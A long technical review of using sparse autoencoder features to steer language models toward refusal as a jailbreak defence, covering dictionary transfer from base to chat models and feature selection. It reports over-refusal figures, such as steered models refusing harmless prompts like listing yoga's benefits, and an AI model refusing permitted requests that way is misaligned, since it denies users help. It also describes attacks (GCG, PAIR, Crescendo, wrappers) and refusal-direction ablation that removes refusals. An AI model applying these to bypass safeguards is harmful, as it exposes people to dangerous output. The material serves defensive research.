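# Steering refusal with sparse autoencoder features to make language models resist jailbreaks

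## Background: refusal, jailbreaks, sparse autoencoders and steering

Refusal steering makes a language model refuse more harmful requests by changing its internal activations while it runs, not its trained weights. One form uses a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites those activations as a sum of a few components, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers find features that become active when the model refuses a request, force them to a high value, and test whether the model then better resists jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

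The method needs access to a model's internals, so most tests use open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the network). The leading commercial systems are much larger, and the results may not carry over to them.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. How much the chat model refuses depends heavily on the post-training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate example answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds a written justification for each safety decision.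 Preference optimization, in a variant called ORPO, shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

They then tried 420 harmful requests from a set called StrongREJECT, some plain and some in simple disguises, 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, and 250 harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. The results for Gemma-2-9B were these:

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
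|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference optimization (ORPO) | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

The version that best resisted attack refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts, while the version that rarely over-refused still answered more than a third of the adversarial ones. Llama did worse than Gemma under ORPO, giving harmful replies to 21.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts and refusing 34.4% of the harmless set. Ordinary training therefore involves a tradeoff between safety and over-refusal even without steering.

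### Why trained refusal fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of inputs than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that it never learned to refuse. Attacks designed around these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts Wei and colleagues tried on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the day. Those models are long superseded, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the explanation, adding that safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

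Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training is "shallow", meaning that a safety-trained model's output differs from its base model's almost only in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as typical of current models. If an attack gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, the model is therefore unlikely to refuse later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) links the problem to a model's tendency to continue in the same vein as what it has already written.

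Jailbreaks spread over several turns are even harder to defend against. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content. Automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, although in earlier work circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

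To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activations. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on single-turn examples. The researchers then took a harmful reply from the end of a successful attack and fed it back to the model with more and more of the preceding conversation attached. As the history grew, the classifiers generally labelled fewer tokens in the same reply as harmful. They suggest this may happen because no single turn contains anything openly harmful, so the activations stay in a "benign" region and do not trigger refusal. Their detailed analysis covers only five conversations.

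### The attacks and the measures

Tests of feature steering use five families of attack. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two of these, wrappers and rewritten requests, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. The other three are published methods that O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran against Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*.

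- Wrapper templates leave the harmful request intact and surround it with other text, such as a role-play scenario.
- Rewritten requests paraphrase the original, often with the help of another language model, so that its wording disappears.
- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a computer search that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that suppresses refusal when it follows the request. Strings found on one model sometimes work on another.
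- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) sets one language model to attack another. The attacker revises its prompt after each attempt, with a third model judging the result.
- Crescendo opens with innocuous questions on a topic and moves by degrees towards the harmful one. O'Brien and colleagues allowed it ten turns.

The unsafe-prompt refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that it refuses. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that draw out the harmful content. Heavy steering can lower this rate by causing collapse, where the model produces broken or repetitive text that is too useless to be harmful, so a low attack success rate does not by itself mean that the model refused.

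Six benchmarks recur:

- WildGuard, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, contains direct and disguised prompts, harmful and harmless, in 13 risk categories. The name also covers a classifier that detects harmful prompts and refusals.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with safe prompts that sound alarming ("How can I kill a Python process?"), alongside plainly unsafe ones.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects.
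- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.
- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems in words.
- IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

The safety figures are less precise than they look. Three people labelled each WildGuard test item, and their agreement was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic judges also differ. Rao and colleagues compared them on replies to XSTest prompts using F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A detector that looks for stock refusal phrases scored 71.0 out of 100, against 92.8 for the WildGuard classifier and 98.1 for GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts by matching phrases, so the last column of the table above is only approximate.

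### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Chat models of this kind are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a learned representation of that token. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it. First an attention step brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes the result. For the vector xᵢ of the token at position i:

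x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so a researcher can steer the model by adding another vector between two layers, which changes the input to every later layer.

The difficulty is knowing what to add. A single entry of the residual stream seldom corresponds to one recognizable concept. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model packs many concepts into the same entries, and Assogba and colleagues suggest this as one reason why defences that work on raw activations damage unrelated abilities. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack the mixture. It takes a residual-stream vector h, turns it into a much longer vector z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds an approximation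 ĥ from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec are learned. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which measures how strongly that feature is present. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the residual stream. The function σ enforces sparsity. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the difference between ĥ and h over a large body of text while keeping few features active at once. O'Brien and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features for Phi-3 Mini, eight times the dimension of the residual stream, with 32 active per token.

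A toy example with a two-dimensional residual stream and three features shows the arithmetic. Let h = (3, 2), let σ be ReLU, and let each row of W_enc equal the matching decoder direction. Every entry of b_enc is −0.5, and b_dec is zero. The features' meanings are invented.

| Feature | Decoder direction | W_enc h + b_enc | Activation z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
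| 2: request for instructions | (0, 1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3: refusal | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.8 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −3.9 | 0 |

The rebuilt vector is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). It differs from h by (0.5, 0.5), which is the reconstruction error. The refusal feature has zero activation here. Feature steering sets that activation to a chosen positive number, which moves the residual stream along (−0.6, −0.8) regardless of the prompt. In a real dictionary, researchers infer each feature's meaning from the text that activates it, so "refusal feature" is always an interpretation that needs testing.

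### The refusal direction

A simpler way to find something to add needs no dictionary at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group, and subtracted:

r = mean(x on harmful prompts) − mean(x on harmless prompts)

They did this at every layer, for each of the few formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, and so had many candidate vectors. From these they kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change, on separate validation prompts. Steering then adds a multiple of the vector:

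x′ = x + αr

A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. Arditi and colleagues added r at full size (α = 1), at the layer it came from and for every token. Steering researchers often call this dense steering, because r comes directly from the activations and generally has no zero entries.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding r made the models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the component along r from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, harmful instructions produced a strong component along r, but adding an adversarial suffix shrank that component to about the level seen with harmless instructions. This suggests that steering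 might work as a defence, because if the suffix works by suppressing the refusal signal, restoring the signal should counter it. The evidence that suffixes work this way comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues also caution that r might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals and responses to requests that were beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. The vectors were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6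 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. The choice of vector instead changed how the model refused, for instance by citing policy or asking for missing context. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues attributed this to a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialized features that account for the style.

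### Where the idea came from

Steering with features is slightly older than the refusal-direction paper. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and showed that changing those features could steer its output. Other researchers soon looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, but they wanted to weaken refusal and so jailbreak the model, rather than make it resist jailbreaks.

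In a November 2024 paper, revised in May 2025, O'Brien and colleagues did the reverse and amplified refusal features in the same model as a defence. They argued that most defences either train the model against particular attacks or filter its inputs and outputs, and that no such defence can anticipate every attack. Intervening on refusal itself would not require knowing which jailbreak was coming, and developers could switch the intervention on or adjust it without retraining. In their tests, the steered Phi-3 Mini refused many more harmful prompts. It also refused more harmless ones, as they had expected, but they were surprised that it got worse at MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

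## The dictionary: do features learned on a base model work in the chat model?

Feature steering requires a dictionary, and training one takes a lot of computing. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a week on a data-centre graphics processor to train their autoencoders for Phi-3 Mini. Public dictionaries exist for some open models, and CC-Delta, the defence that Assogba and colleagues tested, uses them. But many public dictionaries were trained on base models, while steering aims to strengthen refusal in the chat model. For example, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in Gemma and Llama chat models using the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, which were trained on base models.

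Whether such a dictionary is good enough depends on which model supplies the activations and what text researchers run through that model to collect them. People often conflate these two choices, but researchers can vary them separately, for example by running a base model on chat logs or a chat model on web pages.

### Which model supplies the activations

In July 2024, interpretability researchers trained pairs of autoencoders for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on the activations of each base model and one on those of its chat version. They trained all of them on the Pile, a large open text collection, so only the model differed within each pair. They then ran each autoencoder on the other model in its pair, replacing the residual stream at a middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They measured next-token loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual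 next token.

Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 with no autoencoder, and 10.37 when the researchers set the residual stream at that layer to zero. Its loss was nearly the same with the base-trained autoencoder as with the chat-trained one, though the base-trained one activated more features per token. Both autoencoders did worse on about 50 instructions and the chat model's replies than on the Pile, but the base-trained one still did about as well as the chat-trained one.

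However, each autoencoder rebuilt a few tokens of the opposite model very badly, those with unusually long activation vectors. In Mistral's chat model these were about 0.2% of tokens, nearly all of them newlines or the marker that begins a text. The results above leave these tokens out because a handful of them can distort the loss for everything that follows. Training the base autoencoder further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed the problem, whereas training one from scratch takes 800 million. Transfer did not work at all for Gemma v1 2B. Its base and chat versions have unusually different weights, which probably explains the failure.

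Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately, on six newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on the base models' activations on web text, then measured the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction missed. Switching the base model from web text to chat logs raised that share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%, so changing the text increased the error more than changing the model did.

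The transferred autoencoders were about 9% worse than those trained directly on chat models and chat logs. The true gap may be larger, since the chat-trained autoencoders were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. Qwen2.5 lost very little in any of these steps, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

Yeo and colleagues checked whether Gemma's earlier failure carried over to Gemma-2-2B. They took Gemma Scope autoencoders for layers 12 to 16 and trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with various chat models. These are the next-token losses at layer 15:

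| Text | No autoencoder | Base-trained autoencoder | After further training on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (the Pile) | 2.859 | 2.987 | 2.934 |
| The chat model's own replies | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.321 |
| Harmful prompts in chat format | 5.646 | 5.365 | 5.625 |

On web text, the two autoencoders perform similarly. On the model's own replies, the base-trained autoencoder raised the loss by 0.146 and the further-trained one by 0.022. Yeo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their purpose because they pick features from the prompt. It could matter more for steering that continues while the model writes its reply, unless the method adds the reconstruction error back in. The last row is hard to interpret because chat training does not teach a model to predict the user's words, and both autoencoders gave a lower loss than the untouched model.

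Yeo and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with each autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The cosine similarity was 0.86 for the base-trained autoencoder and 0.98 for the one with further training. The base dictionary captures most of the refusal direction but loses a noticeable part of it. The further training used only conversations, so the improvement may come as much from the conversational text as from the chat model.

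### Which text the model reads

Later in 2024 some of the researchers behind the Mistral and Qwen tests took up the question of text, with refusal as the test case. They kept the model fixed, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, and trained two autoencoders on its middle layer, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens. One learned from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format, so formatting could not explain a difference. General measures of quality favoured each autoencoder on the kind of text it had learned from:

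| Autoencoder's training text | Test text | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |

These gaps are modest, but the gap on refusal was much larger. The researchers ranked each dictionary's features by how differently they activated on harmful and harmless prompts, took the top k, and found the weighted sum of their decoder directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 features to get closer to the refusal direction than a single feature from the chat-log dictionary.

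The top features also differed in what they activated on. The two strongest in the chat-log dictionary activated on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The strongest in the web-text dictionary also activated on formatting tokens, but often at the end of an assistant's reply, with no clear link to refusal. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to track harmful subject matter in general, activating on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers argue that harmful subjects are common enough on the web but harmful *instructions* are rare, so an autoencoder with a limited dictionary gains little by giving those instructions their own feature.

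In a steering test, they took the feature from each dictionary that best matched the refusal direction and erased its decoder direction from the model at every layer and token. They then gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Erasing the chat-log feature stopped refusals more effectively than erasing the web-text feature, and slightly more effectively than erasing the refusal direction itself. The test weakened refusal, whereas the defence would strengthen it. But it shows that the model's refusals depended on that direction, so the feature is a reasonable candidate for amplification.

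The researchers then trained two more autoencoders on the Qwen base model, one on chat logs and one on web text. The base-model autoencoder trained on chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model autoencoder trained on web text, and it had a single feature closer to that direction. For refusal, the text mattered more than the model, and Galichin and colleagues later found the same for reconstruction in general. The evidence on refusal is narrow because it comes from one model with half a billion parameters, one autoencoder design, and one autoencoder for each combination of model version and training text.

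O'Brien and colleagues avoided the base-to-chat problem, because they trained on Phi-3 Mini's own activations. Their choice of text was a compromise:

| Source | Share of examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 86.01% | Curated web text |
| LMSYS-Chat | 5.59% | Conversations with various models |
| WildChat | 4.80% | Conversations with ChatGPT |
| WildJailbreak | 1.65% | Synthetic jailbreaks |
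| ToxiGen | 1.45% | Toxic statements about demographic groups |
| WildGuard (training part) | 0.50% | Safety prompts and replies |

The training set had about 2.6 million examples and 2 billion tokens, all in Phi-3 Mini's chat format. O'Brien and colleagues increased the share of conversation to resemble their safety benchmarks, and they describe the best mixture as an open question. Given the Qwen results, more conversation might have produced a cleaner refusal feature, but we can't tell from their experiment. Their results, good and bad, apply to a dictionary trained on the chat model's activations, including those from at least some harmful requests.

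### Did fine-tuning create refusal features or reuse old ones?

Base models rarely refuse harmful requests, so it is surprising that a dictionary learned on one helps with refusal at all. Galichin and colleagues explain this by "feature drift", the idea that fine-tuning adds few new features and mostly changes when and how strongly existing ones activate.

Their general evidence comes from running the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model. They kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9), which were about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. Then they computed two ratios with the base-trained autoencoder:

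explained ratio = (autoencoder's error on the chat activation) / (squared distance between the chat and base activations)

intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in either)

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means that the autoencoder approximates the chat activation better than the base activation does. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two models activate largely different features on the same token. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that low overlap could also mean that the dictionary describes the chat model badly, but they argue that the small loss in reconstruction rules this out.

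Their test on refusal used Gemma-2-2B and a base-trained autoencoder at layer 15. For each feature they compared the average activation on harmful and on harmless prompts, once in the base model and once in the chat model, at the last token before the reply. This gave two rankings of the same dictionary. They took the top k features from each ranking and combined the decoder directions, with no negative weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Cosine similarity with the true direction was as follows:

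| Number of features (k) | Ranked on the base model | Ranked on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both rankings. Galichin and colleagues then erased the combined direction from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful prompts. With 64 features chosen on the chat model, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true refusal direction erased. With features chosen on the base model, the share fell only to about 70%.

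This is good evidence that a dictionary trained on the base model contains directions that the chat model's refusals depend on. I think it is weaker evidence about where refusal came from.

An encoder activates a feature when the input aligns with that feature's learned direction. The features that respond most to harmful prompts in the chat model will therefore tend to have directions that partly align with that model's refusal direction, whatever they represented in the base model.

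Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked instead for features that only the chat model has. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models on the same text. Each feature has one activation, shared by both models, and a separate decoder direction for each model. If a feature's base direction shrinks to zero length but its chat direction does not, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations.

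Minder and colleagues found that the original training method exaggerates the number of chat-only features. Its L1 penalty grows with the length of both decoder directions, so it can push the base direction to zero even though the base model makes some use of the feature. It can also make a concept that both models have look chat-only, because a different set of features reconstructs it on the base side. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were artifacts of these two problems. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the most active features across a batch and does not penalize length, largely avoided both.

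Several of the surviving chat-only features concern refusal, and they are quite specific. One activates strongly on "How to build a bomb?" and not at all on a statement of dislike for French people, while another does the reverse. To test whether chat-only features matter, Minder and colleagues added their contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine reply tokens they examined, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's real predictions, against 6% for the other half. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. Those tokens rarely appear in ordinary web pages, so a dictionary trained on a base model's activations on such text has little chance to learn these features.

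The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Minder and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish new features from old ones whose activation has shifted. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for both models, so a direction that both models have, but that only the chat model uses on harmful requests, may well be classified as chat-only. For steering, a feature's origin matters less than whether the dictionary has a direction that drives refusal and how many features must be combined to form it.

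### Dependence on the random seed

Two training runs on the same model and text can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize similarity, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

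That figure is for the output of a feed-forward layer, whereas most steering takes place in the residual stream. It also depends on the set-up. With 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the shared portion was 42%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and TopK autoencoders, which O'Brien and colleagues used, overlapped less than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Some unshared features had clear explanations, so a single training run probably misses useful features.

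Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, although the model was small and the matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Removing stable features, which recur in at least 95% of runs, damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which recur in at most 5%. As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run. A concept that has its own feature in one dictionary may therefore still be present in another, but divided among several features.

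None of this work looked at refusal features. Unstable features activate less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%), and refusals are rare in web text, so a refusal feature from a web-trained dictionary could plausibly be one of the less reliable ones. The Qwen comparison of web text and chat logs used a single seed for each dictionary, so some of the difference may be due to chance, though a gap of more than 32 features to one seems too large for chance alone.

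### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still have no single feature that is useful for refusal. One reason is that the usual measures of reconstruction average over everything in the text. Suppose, hypothetically, that the difference between refusing and complying accounts for 4% of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that missed this difference entirely but reconstructed everything else perfectly would still explain 96%.

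Measures based on loss can hide the same problem. Researchers often report the "recovered" loss:

recovered loss = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

Here L_clean is the loss of the untouched model, L_spliced the loss with the autoencoder in place, and L_zero the loss with the residual stream set to zero at that layer. Zeroing the residual stream makes the loss very high, so the denominator is large and nearly any reasonable autoencoder gets a high score. For the Mistral chat model, L_zero is 10.37 and L_clean is 1.70, so an autoencoder that raised the loss to 2.00 would score 8.37 / 8.67, or about 97%. In the Qwen case study, the chat-log dictionary recovered 96.2% of the loss on chat text and the web-text dictionary 95.1%, even though only one of them had a good refusal feature.

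The second reason is that a dictionary can reconstruct the refusal direction accurately by spreading it over many features. If the direction is an equal mixture of k perpendicular decoder directions, the reconstruction is perfect, but each feature has a cosine similarity of only 1/√k with the direction, or about 0.18 for k = 32. Clamping one of those features to a high value would then push the residual stream mostly in other directions, with side effects unrelated to refusal. Results on Gemma-2-2B are consistent with this. Yeo and colleagues got a similarity of 0.86 with the whole Gemma Scope dictionary available. In a different base-trained dictionary, from Galichin and colleagues, the top-ranked feature reached 0.10 and the best combination of 64 reached 0.51.

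### Raising refusal with base-trained features

In the most direct test, Galichin and colleagues added their combined direction to the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B's chat version on 100 harmless prompts. With 64 features chosen using the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of the prompts. With 64 features from the same dictionary chosen using the base model's activations, it refused fewer than 5%. So a dictionary trained on the base model can work if researchers use the chat model to choose the features.

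Yeo and colleagues did a similar test by clamping refusal features to fixed values, because these features barely activate on harmless prompts and multiplying their activations does little. With dictionaries trained on the base models, they raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless instructions in the chat versions of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was more sensitive, and larger values quickly produced degenerate text.

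Both experiments used sets of features and relied on the refusal direction to choose or combine them, so they are weaker evidence that a single base-trained feature would be enough. Making the model refuse harmless prompts also shows only that the features can cause refusal, not that they would do so on a jailbreak, where the prompt is designed to prevent refusal.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Galichin and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions it had answered wrongly, using one feature from Qwen-Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models. The feature changed the most likely next token to the opening of a refusal in all 30 cases. But across Kazei's interventions on that model, only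 about a third of such openings became actual refusals, and in the rest the model went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without steering gave the same rate. These refusals concerned unknown facts rather than harm, but a phrase count on harmful prompts could overstate the effect of steering in the same way.

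## Choosing the features that control refusal

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains tens of thousands of unlabeled features. Only a few of them make the model refuse when amplified, and a feature's activity on harmful text is a poor predictor of whether amplifying it will cause refusal.

### Why features that respond to harm may not cause refusal

A feature's encoder weights determine which inputs activate it, while its decoder direction determines what amplifying it does. Training an autoencoder doesn't ensure that a feature which activates on harmful requests will also produce refusals when amplified. Researchers sometimes call a feature an "input feature" if it activates on a recognizable kind of text, and an "output feature" if amplifying it has a recognizable effect on what the model writes. A feature can be both, one, or neither.

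In the toy dictionary from the background section, the weapons feature was active and the refusal feature was not, so someone looking for active features would pick "weapons". Clamping that feature to a higher value would push the residual stream further towards weapons rather than refusal.

A language model writes automatic descriptions of features after seeing the texts that activate them. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that such a description can be accurate about those texts and still fail to predict what steering will do. They therefore used activations only to collect candidate features, and then tested each one by steering with it.

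### Candidates from a single refusal

O'Brien and colleagues first asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and kept every feature that was active on at least two tokens of its refusal. This left 52 candidates out of 24,576 features. They assumed that a limited set of features controls most refusals, so the important ones should be active in any typical refusal.

The second stage needed labelled prompts, so they drew a random sample of 250 from the WildGuard test set. The model answered all 250 with each candidate clamped in turn to 12, because early trials had shown that the output usually began to change at values above 10. They used a classifier to count the refusals among the 13,000 steered replies. WildGuard covers many kinds of harm, so this stage also tested whether features found in a refusal about a homemade weapon worked on other topics.

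These are ten of the 53 results, with gaps calculated from unrounded rates:

| Feature clamped to 12 | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 5.8% | 52 |
| 22373 | 97% | 65% | 32 |
| 20528 | 84% | 18% | 67 |
| 10220 | 71% | 14% | 57 |
| 8682 | 69% | 18% | 51 |
| 10120 | 68% | 15% | 54 |
| 24111 | 67% | 13% | 54 |
| 14522 | 58% | 5% | 52 |
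| 7866 | 58% | 16% | 41 |
| 216 | 34% | 30% | 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main experiments because it produced the largest increase in refusals of unsafe prompts. However, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was smaller than in the unsteered model. The unsteered percentages match 65 refusals among 113 unsafe prompts and 8 among 137 safe ones. Based on those counts, steering with feature 22373 added 45 refusals of unsafe prompts and 81 of safe ones, while feature 20528 added 30 refusals of unsafe prompts and 16 of safe ones.

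Five of the 52 features had a wider gap than the unsteered model. For one of them, feature 14522, the improvement was a single safe prompt. Only nine features made the model refuse more than one additional unsafe prompt, and 39 made it refuse fewer. So most features that are active during a refusal do not cause refusals, at least at this clamp value. Feature 216, the clearest case, was active while the model declined to explain Molotov cocktails, but amplifying it made the model talk about Western philosophy whatever the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also list feature 7866 among those that control refusal, but in the search it hardly changed refusals of unsafe prompts and nearly tripled refusals of safe ones.

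Comparing all candidates at one clamp value makes it hard to separate a feature's strength from its selectivity. Feature 22373 may be stronger than the others, so that a clamp of 12 is too high for it. On the full WildGuard test, lowering its clamp to 10 raised the gap from 28 points to 50, slightly below the unsteered model's 52. Feature 20528, clamped at 12, reached 60. On XSTest, the gap was 60 points with feature 20528 and 48 with feature 22373, both below the unsteered model's 69.

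The choice is easier to defend if a separate gate prevents steering on harmless prompts. If that gate were perfect, over-refusal would not matter, and the best feature would be the one that makes the model refuse unsafe prompts most often. Without a gate, feature 20528 looks better on both test sets, and steering with it also lowered benchmark scores less.

The same procedure worked better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where it produced two features, 22992 and 28305. O'Brien and colleagues tested both over a range of much lower clamp values. With feature 28305 clamped at 2.5, the model refused 80.0% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts and 11.9% of the safe ones. This gap of 68 points was wider than the 57 points without steering, but the model's mathematics score had already fallen. A single refusal can therefore be enough to find a useful feature, but which feature researchers choose depends on how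 they score the candidates and at what steering strength.

The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main WildGuard results. Selecting on test data tends to overstate how well a method works, but the effect here is probably small next to the rise of nearly 40 points in refusals of unsafe prompts.

### Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts

A second way to find candidates is to rank features by how differently they activate on harmful and harmless prompts, as in the Qwen case study and the work of Galichin and colleagues. This method needs two labelled sets of prompts but no replies. But the two sets usually differ in more than whether the model should refuse. If the harmful prompts mention bombs and the harmless ones mention recipes, a feature for explosives will rank highly whether or not it affects refusal.

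Matched prompts reduce this problem. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks and paired each with a safe request from the same setting. For example, one harmful prompt asks how to disguise illicit cash as small donations to a film's crowdfunding campaign, and its safe partner asks how independent filmmakers legitimately build support for such a campaign.

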